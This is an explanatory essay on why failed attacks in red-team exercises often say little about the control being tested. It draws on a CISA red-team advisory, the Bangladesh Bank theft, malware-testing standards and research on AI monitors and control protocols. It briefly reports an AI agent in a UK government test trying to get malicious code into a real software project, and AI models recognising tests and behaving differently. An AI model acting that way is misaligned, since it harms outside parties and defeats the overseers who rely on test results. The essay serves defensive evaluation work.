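# Red-Team Exercises Where the Defense Held for Reasons Unrelated to the Control Being Tested

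## What it means for a defense to hold in a red-team exercise

A red-team exercise is an authorized mock attack on an organization's defenses. The red team is the people or software that play the attacker, and the blue team is the defenders, when they take part. The color comes from military usage, where red marks a hostile or suspect identity. *Red Teaming with Artificial Intelligence-Driven Cyberattacks* (2025), a literature review, describes two uses of "red team" in computer security. In training exercises, the red team acts out a threat while a blue team defends. In security testing, the red team is the group of testers. Banks, government departments and AI developers run exercises of one kind or the other.

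In its glossary entry for *red team*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) says that red teams demonstrate both the impact of successful attacks and "what works for the defenders". The second is harder to demonstrate. A successful attack shows that the defenses had a hole, but without closer inspection, a failed attack looks the same whether the defenses worked as intended or the attacker's software crashed.

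In security work, a control is any safeguard, from a door lock to a program that scans outgoing mail. The control under test is the one whose effect the organizers want to measure. A barrier is anything designed to stop an attack, including the control under test, and most serious systems have several. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, explains that single safeguards for AI systems have limits, so preventing some harms may take "defence-in-depth", such as combining a model trained for safety with input filters, output filters and content monitors. Layering makes the system safer, but it also makes a failed attack harder to interpret, because any of the four layers could have stopped it.

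### Finding weaknesses and measuring a safeguard

The most familiar kind of authorized attack is the penetration test, which mainly serves to find weaknesses. In *CHECK penetration testing*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre compares it to a doctor's visit that finds high blood pressure in time to treat it. The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) says such tests give useful detail about technical flaws, but often in one isolated system, and don't show how a whole organization would fare against a targeted attack. The framework's own red-team tests therefore run on a bank's live systems, imitate attackers who might plausibly target that bank, and cover staff and procedures as well as technology. Only a small group inside the bank knows about the test. It shows the bank its strengths and weaknesses, without a pass or fail result.

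An exercise that measures one safeguard has a narrower and in some ways more demanding goal. Under NIST's glossary entry *security assessment*, controls should be "implemented correctly, operating as intended, and producing the desired outcome". NIST's entry *Test* describes the method, which is to exercise the thing being assessed under specified conditions and compare its actual behavior with the expected behavior. If a bank has bought a tool that spots criminals logging in with stolen passwords, a penetration tester who gets in through an unpatched server has done good work, but the break-in doesn't help measure the tool because it never touched it.

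The two kinds of exercise also differ in what can be concluded from a failed attack. In a hunt for weaknesses, a failed attack is a non-finding, and people who run such hunts know not to rely on it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists among the challenges of red-teaming that red teams sometimes miss vulnerabilities. *NIST 800-53 CA-8*, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's page on one entry in a US catalogue of security controls, notes that testers can also use a penetration test to gauge how well a system resists attack, but only within set limits of time, resources and skill. The result, accurately stated, is that a particular team with particular tools did not get in within, say, two weeks. In an exercise that measures a safeguard, though, failed attacks are the main evidence, and interpreting them requires knowing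 why they failed.

Where the system includes an AI model, the control under test is often a monitor, meaning a person or program that watches activity and flags or blocks what looks harmful. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the research organization GovAI, describes an arrangement in which AI companies have separate models review transcripts of what their AI agents have already done, and human reviewers examine whatever the monitor flags. Anthropic and OpenAI test the monitor with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts containing the kind of harmful actions that a model with the wrong aims might take. A monitor is usually one part of a control protocol, a set procedure for using an AI model safely even if the model is trying to cause harm. Casper and Mindermann describe one line of research in which humans and weaker, relatively trusted models watch over a smarter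 model that nobody yet trusts.

### The outcome and the reason

An attack can fail for reasons unrelated to the defender's safeguards. During a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, an AI agent tried to get malicious code into a real software project. CIR Magazine reported in *AI agents cross test boundaries in govt assessment* in August 2026 that the attempt failed after the project's maintainer rejected the code, and that the institute found no evidence of real-world harm. The maintainer looked after an outside project and was not part of the institute's safeguards, so the rejection is not evidence that those safeguards worked. The magazine understood that the institute was tightening internet access and introducing real-time monitoring of its agents.

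A control can also work while the system around it fails. GovAI points out that Anthropic publishes how often its monitor flags synthetic attacks, but not how often the flagged transcripts reach a human reviewer, and later filters can discard them before then. A monitor in such a pipeline could flag every attack while reviewers never see some of them.

Sometimes a defense holds because of an exercise artifact, which is a feature of the test that is absent from real conditions and changes the outcome. For example, the test server might shut down at six every evening and cut off an attack that would have continued on the real server. An AI attacker's recognition that it is in a test is also an artifact if the model then behaves differently. Casper and Mindermann report that models can now often detect tests, and that this makes test results less trustworthy. Artifacts can also favor the attacker,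 such as when guards ignore an alarm because they have heard that a drill is on.

Before anyone can credit the control under test, they have to know that the attack reached it. An arrival is an attack attempt that did. Many attempts never reach the control because the attack code is faulty, time runs out, or another barrier intervenes first. Those attempts provide no evidence of how the control would have behaved.

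### Three claims a failed attack may support

Organizers use failed attacks to support three different claims. The system claim is that the whole system held on this occasion. The control claim is that the control being tested works. The forecast claim is that the system will hold against a stronger attacker, or after other barriers change. Someone writing a summary can easily switch between these claims within a sentence or two, but the control claim needs more evidence than the system claim, and the forecast claim needs even more.

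Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, draw a related distinction between describing results, drawing inferences from them and evaluating them. In their imagined medical trial, 65 percent of patients on a new treatment survive three years, against 40 percent on standard care. Those figures describe the patients in the trial. Saying that the treatment would do better among patients in general is an inference, and calling it superior is an evaluation, which may also depend on side effects or cost. They argue that attack success rates (the fraction of attacks that succeed) often cannot support the inferences and evaluations that researchers base on them. The trial at least has a comparison group, whereas a series of failed attacks on a system with several barriers has none unless the organizers build one in. Counting the failed attacks therefore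 cannot show whether the control being tested caused them to fail.

Suppose a company has a monitor check every software change before release. A red team makes 100 attempts to slip in a harmful change, and none succeeds. The logs show that only 12 attempts reached the monitor and the other 88 ended earlier.

All 100 attempts bear on the system claim and support it fairly well, since this red team, with these tools and on these dates, never got through. The company should still check the scoring. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a case in which two AI systems each fall to exactly half of the attacks, and an automated judge decides whether each attack succeeded. The judge is right 80 percent of the time on both systems, but it over-reports success on one and under-reports it on the other, so the recorded rates average 60 and 46 percent. The company should also look for exercise artifacts.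 If a fault in the test network stopped 50 of the attempts, those attacks failed, but it would be odd to say that the system held against them.

Only 12 of the 100 attempts reached the monitor, so the company has only those 12 as evidence that the monitor works. A summary stating that the monitor faced 100 attacks and let none through would overstate the evidence about eightfold. Something behind the monitor, perhaps an engineer who reads each change before release, may have stopped the 12 instead. If the logs show that the monitor blocked all 12 because they were harmful, and not because of an incidental oddity of formatting, then its stop rate (the share of arriving attempts that it stopped) is 12 out of 12. That is encouraging, though 12 is a small number. If the monitor passed all 12 and the engineer caught them, the headline result is still 100 attempts and no successes, even though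 the monitor stopped none of them.

A defense can hold even when the control being tested is weak, because a system can be more secure than its individual components. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes et al., 2025) notes that engineers can build a secure system out of insecure components if they put proper controls around them, and that secure components can combine into a vulnerable system. A system's success in a red-team exercise is therefore weak evidence about the security of any one component.

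Published research also contains mistakes about what a percentage counts. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a comparison of two methods of jailbreaking a chatbot (getting it to comply with requests it should refuse). The published success rates were 89 and 31 percent. The original researchers had sampled 392 responses to each request and scored the most promising one to get the 89 percent figure, but had sampled only one response per request to get the 31 percent figure. Both figures were called attack success rates, although they measured different things. A reader makes the same kind of mistake by taking "no successes in 100" as a fact about the monitor.

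The 100 attempts give very little support to the forecast claim, because 88 of them ended before reaching the monitor. If the company replaces its login system, or the attackers fix their faulty code, up to 88 more attempts will reach a monitor that has been tested on only 12. Those attempts may also differ from the 12. The 12 may have been the most skillful, since they got past everything else, in which case the monitor is better than its record suggests. Or they may have taken a careless route that also made them easy to spot, in which case the monitor is worse than its record suggests.

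An attacker may also be stronger simply by trying more times. If an attack has probability *p* of succeeding on each independent try, it succeeds at least once in *K* tries with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. Chouldechova and colleagues use a 1 percent chance per try and 392 tries, which gives a probability of about 98 percent. The same attack would fail 100 times in a row about 37 percent of the time. So the company could have a clean record even if a persistent attacker would almost certainly breach its system.

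To make a forecast, the company would first have to decide which attacker and which barriers the forecast covers. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that red teams write this down as a threat model that specifies what counts as success, the range of goals the attacker might have, and the attacker's resources and information. The company would then need attempts made under those conditions by attackers of that strength, and enough of those attempts would have to reach the monitor to be worth counting. The ECB similarly holds that banks need more sophisticated testing, with up-to-date threat intelligence, to gain assurance against skilled, well-funded and persistent attackers. Even good evidence of this kind becomes outdated, because developers patch their models against known attacks and attackers look for new ones, in what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls a "cat and mouse"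 game. The company would therefore have to repeat the exercise as attackers' methods change.

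## Reasons an attack fails that have nothing to do with the control under test

Of the 100 attempts on the imagined company's monitor, 88 ended before they reached it, so no one knows whether the monitor would have stopped them. Statisticians would call these attempts censored, a term they also use for patients who leave a medical trial before their outcome is known. The company still needs to know why each of the 88 ended, because the remedies differ. If the attack code was faulty, a programmer has to fix it, and if time ran out, the exercise needs more days. If another barrier stopped the attempt first, that barrier worked and may need no changes.

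A workable method is to trace each attempt from plan to goal and record the first thing that ended it. Seven categories cover most cases: nobody launched the attack, the attack was broken, time or money ran out, an exercise artifact got in the way, another barrier stopped it, the control reacted to something incidental, or the attack succeeded and nobody noticed. The attack reached the control in the sixth case and may have reached it in the seventh. The other five are censored, meaning the attempt ended before it could show whether the control would have stopped it.

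Nearly all of these reasons appear in one exercise, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2023) described in advisory AA23-059A. In 2022 the agency's red team spent three months attacking a large critical infrastructure organization that had requested the test. In the first phase, the team tried to break in, stay hidden and reach two sensitive servers. In the second, it deliberately made its activity easy to notice, staging 13 events to see whether the defenders would react.

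### Where an attempt can end

An attack that nobody launched appears only in the plan. The operator may have dropped the idea, a scheduled script may have failed to start, or an AI model playing the attacker may have declined to attack. The target's logs will be empty for the relevant time, but they would also be empty if logging had failed, so the attacker's own machine is the better place to check. If it holds no record of an outgoing command, the attempt should not count as an attack.

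Broken attacks usually leave an error message or a connection that stops halfway. CISA's team had an attack fail while moving between two servers that manage software across the organization's network. It tried to plant a program that would contact the team over an encrypted web connection, but the program never did. The team then tried a version that used Windows file sharing, which worked. The advisory doesn't explain the first failure, which could have been caused by a bug or a firewall. Whatever the cause, if the team had stopped after the first attempt, its notes would have recorded a failed attack on a server that an attacker could take over.

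When an attack stops because time or money ran out, the attacker's log ends close to the deadline, often with a step that worked or a plan for the next one. The target's logs show no refusal at that point, because nothing on the target's side stopped the attack.

Signs of an exercise artifact tend to appear in how the test was run. Several unrelated attempts may fail at the same minute because a test account expired, or at the same step because the organizers forgot to give that account a permission every real employee has. In a mock assault on a nuclear site, a safety rule might forbid running. Artifacts can also make a control look worse than it is. One of the 13 staged events was a simulated ransomware attack that, unlike real ransomware, did not encrypt the victim's files. A tool that watches for rapid encryption would have had nothing to detect, so the lack of an alert would not have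 been a failure.

If another barrier stopped the attack, that barrier's log should record a block, while the log of the control under test has no entry. CISA's team found a password for the system that manages the organization's computers and phones, and tried it on the vendor's website. The site redirected the team to the organization's own login page, which closed off that route, so the team got administrator control through the system's database instead. The organization's outer defenses had no easily exploitable service across more than three million internet addresses, so the team had to trick employees by email. The team also collected scrambled passwords for 610 service accounts, which are accounts that programs use, but could not crack any of them. The organization deserves credit for these defenses, but its internal monitoring did not stop any of these attempts.

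The team emailed seven employees in the first round, and two fell for the emails. The team had used a commercial mailing platform's tracking features to confirm that its messages reached the inbox, so the organization's mail filter can't explain why some employees did not respond.

A control can also stop an attack by detecting an incidental feature, one the attacker could remove with almost no effort and still do the same damage. The alert should show which rule fired. In one staged event, the team put a well-known malicious file on a domain controller, a server that manages logins for a whole network, and the antivirus program removed it. In another, the team used a stolen administrator account to upload and run a program on a domain controller, and nobody reacted. CISA chose the well-known file to set off an alarm, because antivirus programs carry its signature, a known pattern that identifies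 it. This was a fair test of whether the antivirus program was switched on, but it is poor evidence that the program would have caught a file whose signature it lacked.

Finally, an attack may have worked without leaving any trace in the defenders' records. This happened throughout the first phase, when the organization never detected the team. In the second phase, 10 of the 13 events drew no reported reaction, including the transfer of a gigabyte of mock sensitive data to an outside system. If the organization had scored the exercise by counting its own alerts, it would have recorded almost no activity in three months. The evidence of success was the access the attackers held and the files they had copied, so a scorer has to check both before recording any attempt as failed.

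### Two servers the CISA team did not reach

The organization's staff had asked the team to get into two specialized servers, which the advisory calls SBS 1 and SBS 2 (for "sensitive business system"). By the end of the first phase, the team had full control of three workstations connected to these servers but had not entered either server. The reason was different for each one.

For SBS 1, the team had taken over the workstation of one of the server's administrators. There it found an open connection to a gateway machine that led to the server. The administrator had already logged in, so anyone using the connection would not need to log in again. The team could not exploit the connection directly. It searched the administrator's documents, found a network diagram listing the cloud addresses that the organization trusted, and obtained an address in that range from the same cloud provider.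 The workstation connected successfully to the team's cloud machines. The team planned to come back through that link and use the open gateway connection to reach SBS 1, but the phase ended before it could do so.

The team made two attempts on SBS 2. On an engineer's workstation, it found what looked like passwords typed in the wrong place and tried them on the server, but the attempt failed "for unknown reasons". The passwords may have been old, the team's connection may have been faulty, or some barrier may have blocked the attempt. The team then used another user's credentials from a second workstation and reached a prompt for a multifactor passcode. It had no passcode, and the phase ended before it could try to bypass the prompt.

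The red team reached the passcode prompt once, and the prompt stopped them for the reason it exists, which is to turn away people who have only a password. This is thin evidence, but it is evidence about a specific control. The red team never reached SBS 1, so the exercise did not test that server's defenses, including any passcode prompt it may have. The earlier failure at SBS 2 can't be classed as a stop by the prompt or as an attack that never arrived, so the correct entry for it is "unknown." Counting it as a successful defense would double the prompt's record without any grounds.

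CISA points out a limit to even the good result. The team judged that it could have reused connections like the one on the administrator's workstation to reach any machine open to the users whose workstations it controlled. Such a connection needs no further authentication, so the passcode prompt might never have appeared on that route.

The time limit may not have been the only thing that protected SBS 1. The advisory lists the separate networks and local firewalls around the sensitive servers among the organization's strengths, and it says that strong service-account passwords slowed the team early on. These earlier barriers may have delayed the team by weeks, which would partly explain why it was still planning when the phase ended. Delay is a real effect of a defense, but it protects a server only if the attacker has to stop or someone notices the attack in the meantime. Nobody had noticed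 the red team, but it had a deadline. A criminal group in the same position could have continued after that date.

### The Bangladesh Bank theft

In the CISA exercise, the attackers wrote down what they did and why they stopped. After a real attack, investigators usually have to reconstruct the reasons from the defenders' side, and the accounts may conflict. The theft from Bangladesh's central bank in February 2016 is a good example. It involved no exercise artifacts, but most of the other reasons played a part.

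Thieves broke into Bangladesh Bank's computers and obtained its credentials for SWIFT, the messaging network banks use to order transfers. On February 4 they used the credentials to send payment orders to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, where Bangladesh Bank keeps dollar reserves. The US Department of Justice's *3 North Korean Military Hackers Indicted* attributes the theft to hackers working for North Korea. According to Das and Spicer, who investigated the case for Reuters, the thieves sent 35 orders totaling nearly $1 billion. The Fed rejected all 35 because they lacked the names of correspondent banks, the intermediaries that pass a payment along. The thieves added the names and resent the orders to the same payees.

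The attack itself was faulty, and the thieves fixed it within hours. Bangladesh Bank's *Complaint* (2019), filed in a New York court against the Philippine bank that received most of the money, says that the thieves sent the faulty orders by about 11:30 a.m. New York time and began sending corrected ones at about 12:30 p.m. Someone reviewing the account at noon would have counted 35 rejected orders and might have thought the Fed's defenses were excellent. An hour or two later, the corrected orders passed the same formatting check.

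On the second round the Fed automatically paid five orders, worth $101 million, and held the other 30, worth about $850 million. One of the five, for $20 million, went to a supposed foundation in Sri Lanka and was returned because the thieves had misspelled the name. The other four, worth $81 million, went to accounts in the Philippines, and most of that money then disappeared into casinos.

The complaint gives a slightly different count. It says the thieves first sent 36 orders, of which only the Sri Lankan one was complete, and that after correcting the 35 rejected orders they sent back only 34, forgetting one in their haste. Both versions give 35 complete orders, since the complaint counts one that was complete at first and 34 that were corrected. If the bank is right, one more theft failed for the simplest reason in the classification, because the thieves never sent the corrected order.

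#### Why the Fed held 30 orders

The best evidence is the Fed's written reply to Carolyn Maloney, a member of Congress. The Daily Star's *NY Fed responds, defends its role* quotes it at length. Automated systems at the Fed screen incoming orders for correct formatting and for parties under US sanctions. On the afternoon of February 4, they flagged "several" orders in a batch of 30 for sanctions review. Because the flags came close together, an employee looked at the flagged orders as a group. The Fed judged the activity potentially suspicious and held the payments. These steps protect the Fed from paying someone under sanctions by mistake, and the Fed wrote that they are "not designed to protect our customers from an unauthorised transfer".

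The word "Jupiter" matched the sanctions list, according to people who spoke to Das and Spicer. It was in the address of the Philippine bank branch where the thieves had opened accounts, and it was also the name of an oil tanker and a shipping company that were under US sanctions against Iran but unrelated to the theft. A person familiar with the Fed's handling of the case called it a "total fluke" that the Fed did not pay out the whole sum.

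The Jupiter story is probably true but incomplete. Das and Spicer learned from sources close to Bangladesh Bank and from an internal document that the four orders that cost the bank $81 million also contained the word "Jupiter". If the word was enough to trip the filter, the filter should have caught those four as well. The timing also conflicts. The Fed dates the sanctions flags to Thursday, February 4, while the reporters' sources place the alarm over "Jupiter" in a fuller review on Friday. Maloney asked the Fed how the orders it paid differed from the ones it held, but neither its reply nor the reporting gives a satisfying answer.

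An earlier account gives the Fed's staff more credit. In Reuters' *How a Typo Helped Stop a $1 Billion Bank Heist* (2016), Bangladeshi officials said the Fed grew suspicious because of the unusual number of orders and because the payees were private parties instead of banks. Both accounts could be true if the sanctions flags made employees look at the orders and what they saw then worried them. At the end of Thursday, the Fed sent Dhaka a query about 12 of the orders and pointed out that the payees were individuals, which fits this reading.

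#### Counting the failures both ways

By the simplest count, 31 of the 35 orders (89 percent) failed, and a defender could report that figure. It is much harder to say how many failed because a check recognized fraud, and the answer depends on what counts as a check.

The Fed had no automatic system for detecting fraud before money left, Das and Spicer found, and usually looked for odd patterns a day later. According to a partly redacted compliance manual from the New York Fed, software screens every transaction for sanctions in real time, while a review for improper transfers out of customers' accounts covers the previous business day. The manual does provide for holding payments in advance on the highest-risk accounts and services, but the five orders that the Fed paid were not held.

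If an employee's judgment also counts, the answer rises to as many as 30, because somebody at the Fed looked at a group of orders and recognized that something was wrong, even if a sanctions filter prompted the review. The Sri Lankan payment might make it 31. According to the complaint, staff at the receiving bank flagged that payment for its unusual size as well as for the misspelling. It is sensible to be suspicious of an implausibly large transfer, but the misspelling was incidental, since the thieves could have caught it with a spell-checker.

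The generous count is fair to the employees but misleading about the system. The people who reviewed orders before payment seem to have done well with what they saw. However, they did not see the four orders that took $81 million from the account until the money had gone, and the orders they did see reached them through a filter built for another purpose. If the thieves had opened their accounts at a branch whose address did not trigger that filter, the reviewers might have seen nothing in time. The theft is therefore modest evidence that the Fed's staff could recognize fraud in the orders they reviewed, but it is not evidence that the Fed could reliably get fraudulent orders to them for review.

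A purpose-built check would have had plenty of evidence to use. A source close to Bangladesh Bank told Das and Spicer that the bank had sent the Fed 285 payment orders in the eight months to January 2016, none of them to an individual. Bentley (2016) reports another warning sign in *The New York Fed Came This Close to Stopping the $81 Million*: the false names on the four successful orders also appeared on some of the 30 that the Fed held.

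Meanwhile, nobody in Dhaka noticed that the attack was succeeding. The thieves had disabled the printer that produced paper copies of SWIFT messages. According to a police report that Das and Spicer cite, an official found no printouts on Friday morning, assumed that the printer had broken down again and went home. The Fed's questions were stuck in the same system. Staff did not manage to print the messages until about 12:30 p.m. on Saturday, so for a day and a half the bank had no paper record of the largest theft in its history.

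#### How much of the story rests on unnamed sources

Radio Free Asia's *US Charges Three North Korean Spies for Attempted Cybertheft of $1.3B Worldwide* reports that, according to the US indictment, the attempted theft totaled about $951 million, of which $81 million was sent to the Philippines and $20 million was sent to Sri Lanka and returned. The Fed said in a statement under its general counsel's name that sanctions flags came before the suspicion of fraud.

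The account of the first batch's rejection came from unnamed officials at the two central banks, though the complaint later confirmed it in substance. The most memorable details have weaker support. The match on "Jupiter", the "total fluke" remark, the 285 earlier payments and the repeated names all come from people whom Reuters did not name. So does the first version of the spelling mistake, in which the thieves wrote "fandation" and Deutsche Bank queried it while routing the payment. The complaint gives the spelling as "Fundation" and credits Pan Asia Banking Corporation in Sri Lanka with querying it. The complaint is public and carries a lawyer's name, but it is also one side's argument in a dispute over money.

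No court has settled these points. The bank's lawsuit in New York was still open in April 2026, when Masley (2026) ruled in *Bangladesh Bank v Rizal Commercial Banking Corp* that several documents should stay sealed. In Dhaka, the police missed the deadline for their investigation report for the hundredth time in November 2026, and $66.4 million was still missing, according to the Bangladeshi news site bdnews24 (2026).

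Unlike these investigators, the organizers of an exercise can decide in advance what to record and can question the attacker afterward. They can use the signs below to start sorting the failed attempts.

| Reason the attack failed | Telltale sign in the records | First question to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody launched it | The plan lists an attempt, but the attacker's machine has no outgoing command | Did anything leave the attacker's machine? |
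| The attack was broken | An error message, a half-finished connection or a program that never called back | Does the same attack work on a target with no defenses? |
| Time or budget ran out | The attacker's log ends near the deadline, with no refusal from the target | What was the attacker about to try next? |
| An exercise artifact stopped it | Unrelated attempts fail at the same moment or the same step | Would this obstacle exist outside the test? |
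| Another barrier stopped it first | That barrier's log has a block, and the log of the control under test has no entry | Did the attempt ever reach the control under test? |
| The control reacted to an incidental feature | The alert names a rule unrelated to the harm, such as a formatting error or a familiar file | Could the attacker remove that feature cheaply and still do the damage? |
| The attack succeeded and nobody noticed | The defenders' log is quiet, but the attacker holds data or access | What can the attacker produce as proof? |

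## Making sure a working attack reaches the control

The 88 attempts that never reached the imagined company's monitor provide no evidence about it, even after sorting. The organizers could have prevented much of this waste by checking before the exercise that the attack worked with the monitor off, and by helping the red team reach the monitor if it got stuck during the exercise. They needed to do both, because a broken attack can still reach the monitor and a working one can get stuck on the way.

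### Writing down the expected path

Organizers should begin by writing down how they expect the control to stop the attack. For the company's monitor, they might write that the red team will use an ordinary developer's account to submit a software change that sends customers' passwords to an outside address. The change will join the queue for release. The monitor will read it, score it as dangerous because of the lines that send the passwords out, and block the release. An alert quoting those lines will go to the security staff.

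Each step in the account should leave a record that someone can look up afterward. If the monitor blocks the change but the alert cites a missing copyright notice, the organizers will see immediately that they hadn't predicted that reason. Without a written prediction, they could easily mistake any block for the one they expected.

Writing out the path can also expose a flaw in the test in time to fix it. Suppose the planned attack contacts an unfamiliar address, and the company's build system, which turns code into a finished program, rejects such code before it reaches the monitor. The red team could choose a different harmful change, such as one that makes the login page accept a secret master password, or the organizers could add the red team's address to the build system's approved list and note that they did so.

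*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which sets EU rules for testing banks and other financial institutions, requires the red team's plan to describe each expected attack path and what must be in place for it to work. After the test, the defenders list the steps they detected and attach the matching log entries. The regulation doesn't require anyone to name in advance the control that should stop each step. An organization that wants to measure one control should add that information to the plan.

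### Running the attack with the control off

A positive control is a run with the control under test turned off and everything else set up as it will be in the exercise. The organizers count the attempts that reach the point where the control would have acted and calculate the fraction that succeed. This baseline fraction largely determines how strongly a series of failed attacks in the exercise suggests that the control works.

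Suppose 50 attempts reach the company's monitor and all 50 fail. If the attack succeeds only 5 percent of the time with the monitor off, the chance of 50 straight failures with a monitor that does nothing is 0.95^50, or about 8 percent. If the attack instead succeeds 60 percent of the time, that chance is 0.4^50, which is negligible.

| Success rate with the control off | Chance of 50 straight failures if the control does nothing | Straight failures needed to bring that chance below 5 percent |
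|---|---|---|
| 1% | 61% | 299 |
| 5% | 8% | 59 |
| 20% | About 1 in 70,000 | 14 |
| 60% | Negligible | 4 |

The last column is a good reason to improve the attack before repeating it. A red team that raises its attack's baseline success rate from 5 percent to 60 percent can learn as much from 4 attempts as from 59. If the baseline is zero, the exercise shouldn't start, because every attempt will fail whether or not the control works.

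These figures assume that the attempts are independent. If the red team runs the same faulty script 50 times, that counts as one failure. The baseline is also only an estimate. One success in 20 runs suggests a rate of 5 percent, but the true rate could easily be 1 percent or 15 percent, and the organizers have to allow for that in their calculations.

Logs of what the monitor blocked are useful but do not replace a baseline. If the monitor blocks 50 defective attacks, the company learns that the monitor detects defective attacks, which may look quite different from working ones.

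### Assay sensitivity in drug trials

Medical researchers use the term "assay sensitivity" for what a positive control establishes. The US Food and Drug Administration's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001) defines it as a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. The document is the agency's edition of ICH E10, a nonbinding international guideline for drug trials.

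The problem is most serious in a non-inferiority trial, which aims to show that a new drug is not worse than an established one by more than a set margin. If patients in both groups do equally well, both drugs may have worked, or neither may have had any effect in that trial. The FDA's list of possible causes for the second case includes patients who don't take their medicine, never had the disease, or tend to get better on their own. Broken attacks in a red-team exercise are like patients who would have recovered anyway, because they fail whether or not the control works.

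The FDA recommends a three-arm trial to check whether the trial can detect a drug's effect. Some patients get the new drug, some get a drug already known to work, and some get a placebo. If the known drug beats the placebo, the trial could detect an effect, so a new drug that does no better than the placebo probably doesn't work. In medicine, "positive control" usually means the group on the known drug. In a red-team exercise, the runs with the security control off are closer to the placebo group, although, like a positive control, they also show that the result could have come out differently.

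Red teams could also use a version of the third arm. If attacks succeed just as often with the monitor on as off, the monitor may be useless, or the organizers may have forgotten to connect it. Running the same attacks against a barrier known to stop them would show whether the test can register a successful defense.

The FDA also points out that researchers have less reason to run a careful trial when they hope to find no difference between two treatments, because most mistakes hide differences. An organization that hopes its red team will fail has the same incentive, since each broken attack or expired test account improves the defenders' record. A positive control largely corrects this incentive because sloppy work visibly lowers the baseline.

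For the comparison to be fair, the two sets of runs should differ only in whether the control is on. Organizers can borrow randomization and blinding from drug trials. They can shuffle the order of the runs so that the red team doesn't do all its practice against an undefended system and then bring a better attack to the defended one. They can also avoid telling the red team which runs have the control on, because people may try less hard once they believe an attempt is hopeless.

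#### When nobody can turn the control off

A bank can't turn off fraud detection on live payments just to measure the losses. Drug trials face a similar problem, and the FDA considers a placebo generally inappropriate when an existing treatment is known to prevent death or irreversible harm. One compromise it describes is to include a placebo group only for a short period at the start of a trial, long enough to show that the trial can detect short-term effects. Similarly, for one afternoon a company could let its monitor score changes without blocking them, with an engineer standing by to reverse each attack. Or it could run the positive control on a copy of the system, if the copy is close enough to the original.

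Researchers who can't use a placebo may rely on earlier trials in which the established drug reliably beat one. The new trial then has to follow the earlier designs closely, and someone has to check afterward that it did. The FDA warns that this doesn't work for some diseases, such as depression, anxiety and seasonal allergies, because drugs known to work often fail to beat a placebo even in well-run trials. A red team that says its attack worked at another bank last year is making the same kind of argument, and I would be cautious about it.

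The other bank may run different software, and vendors may have fixed the hole since then.

### Checking that malware runs

Testers of antivirus programs have the same problem with every piece of malware they collect. *Best Practices for Dynamic Testing* (2016) covers tests that run live malware on a computer to see whether the antivirus program intervenes. The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), an industry group, adopted the text in 2008. The group tells testers to choose samples that "work" and to verify that each one did something malicious in the test environment. It rules out corrupted or incomplete files and considers the quality of samples more important than their number.

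AMTSO's *Suggested Methods for the Validation of Samples* (2016) describes two ways to check a sample. Testers can watch it run with monitoring tools, although some malware behaves differently when it detects them. They can also run it, shut the computer down, and look for changes to the files and settings, while recording network traffic from outside the machine. Either way, they have to discount activity from the sample's packer, a wrapper that compresses or protects a program. A packer may list running programs or install a driver, which looks malicious even if the program inside does nothing.

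If testers can't check every sample this way, AMTSO asks them to at least confirm that each one loads on a suitable operating system. This is a much weaker check, because a program can load and then do no harm.

AMTSO's *Sample Selection for Testing* (2018) warns that scanning a sample with several antivirus programs is not, by itself, a reliable way to validate it. Scanners may flag a damaged copy of a well-known virus because it still contains the pattern they look for. This method also favors samples that antivirus programs already catch, which would make the products look better than they are.

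The check must run in the same environment as the test. Many malicious programs don't show their full behavior on a virtual machine (a simulated computer), so AMTSO recommends physical computers. Some malware needs an internet connection or a particular banking website, and a tester who blocks the connection for safety may disable the attack. How the malware arrives also matters, because an antivirus program may monitor downloads more closely than files a tester copies in by hand.

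AMTSO also advises testers to run harmless programs to see whether the product blocks those too, and red teams should do the same. A monitor that blocks every software change would stop every attack. A positive control would not expose this problem, because the attacks would succeed with the monitor off. Submitting a few dozen ordinary changes would expose it within a day.

Turning protections off can also mislead people. According to eWeek's *AV Testing Body Approves New Guidelines for Anti-Malware Products*, AMTSO criticized tests that disabled part of a product to isolate one layer of protection. The objection is fair if the tester presents the result as a measure of the whole product. A positive control turns off only the control under test, but if another barrier depends on data from the monitor, turning off the monitor weakens both, and the company will overestimate how much protection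 the monitor itself provides.

### Rating how hard a test email is to spot

Nobody can turn off an employee's judgment, so an attack on people needs a different check. Many organizations send their staff fake phishing emails, which try to trick the reader into clicking a link, and count how many people click. A low click rate may mean the staff are alert, or that the email was too unconvincing to fool anyone.

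In its user guide to the Phish Scale, NIST (2023) gives a method for rating how difficult a phishing email is for people to detect. The rating combines the cues that might give the email away, such as errors, with premise alignment, which is how well the email's story fits the recipient's situation. A fake invoice is a good fit for someone who pays invoices all day but a poor one for a laboratory technician.

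Click rates in a NIST presentation on the scale range from 3.2 to 49.3 percent. An organization whose click rate drops from 20 to 5 percent after a training course therefore has to check that the second email was as hard to spot as the first before concluding that the course worked. Training staff use the scale to put click rates and report rates in context (NIST, 2023).

The scale is weaker than a positive control because someone rates the email without testing it on anyone. To measure a training course's effect, an organization could also send the same email to randomly chosen employees who haven't taken the course yet and use their click rate as a baseline.

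### Defenses that broke the attack

In a well-known case from research on image classifiers, programs that label pictures, defenses looked strong because the attacks on them malfunctioned. An attacker can often make a classifier mislabel a picture by changing the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. To find these changes, the attacker calculates a gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the classifier's answer. The attacker then adjusts the pixels in the most damaging direction and repeats the calculation.

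In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defenses from papers at a leading machine-learning conference. Seven interfered with the gradient. Some added a processing step that has no useful gradient, and others altered each picture at random, so that a calculation for one version didn't fit the next. Standard attacks followed useless directions and failed, and the defenses' inventors took this as evidence of security.

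The three researchers repaired the attacks. Where a processing step had no useful gradient, they substituted a smooth approximation of that step when calculating the gradient. Where a defense was random, they averaged the gradient over many random versions. The repaired attacks defeated six of the seven defenses completely and the seventh partially.

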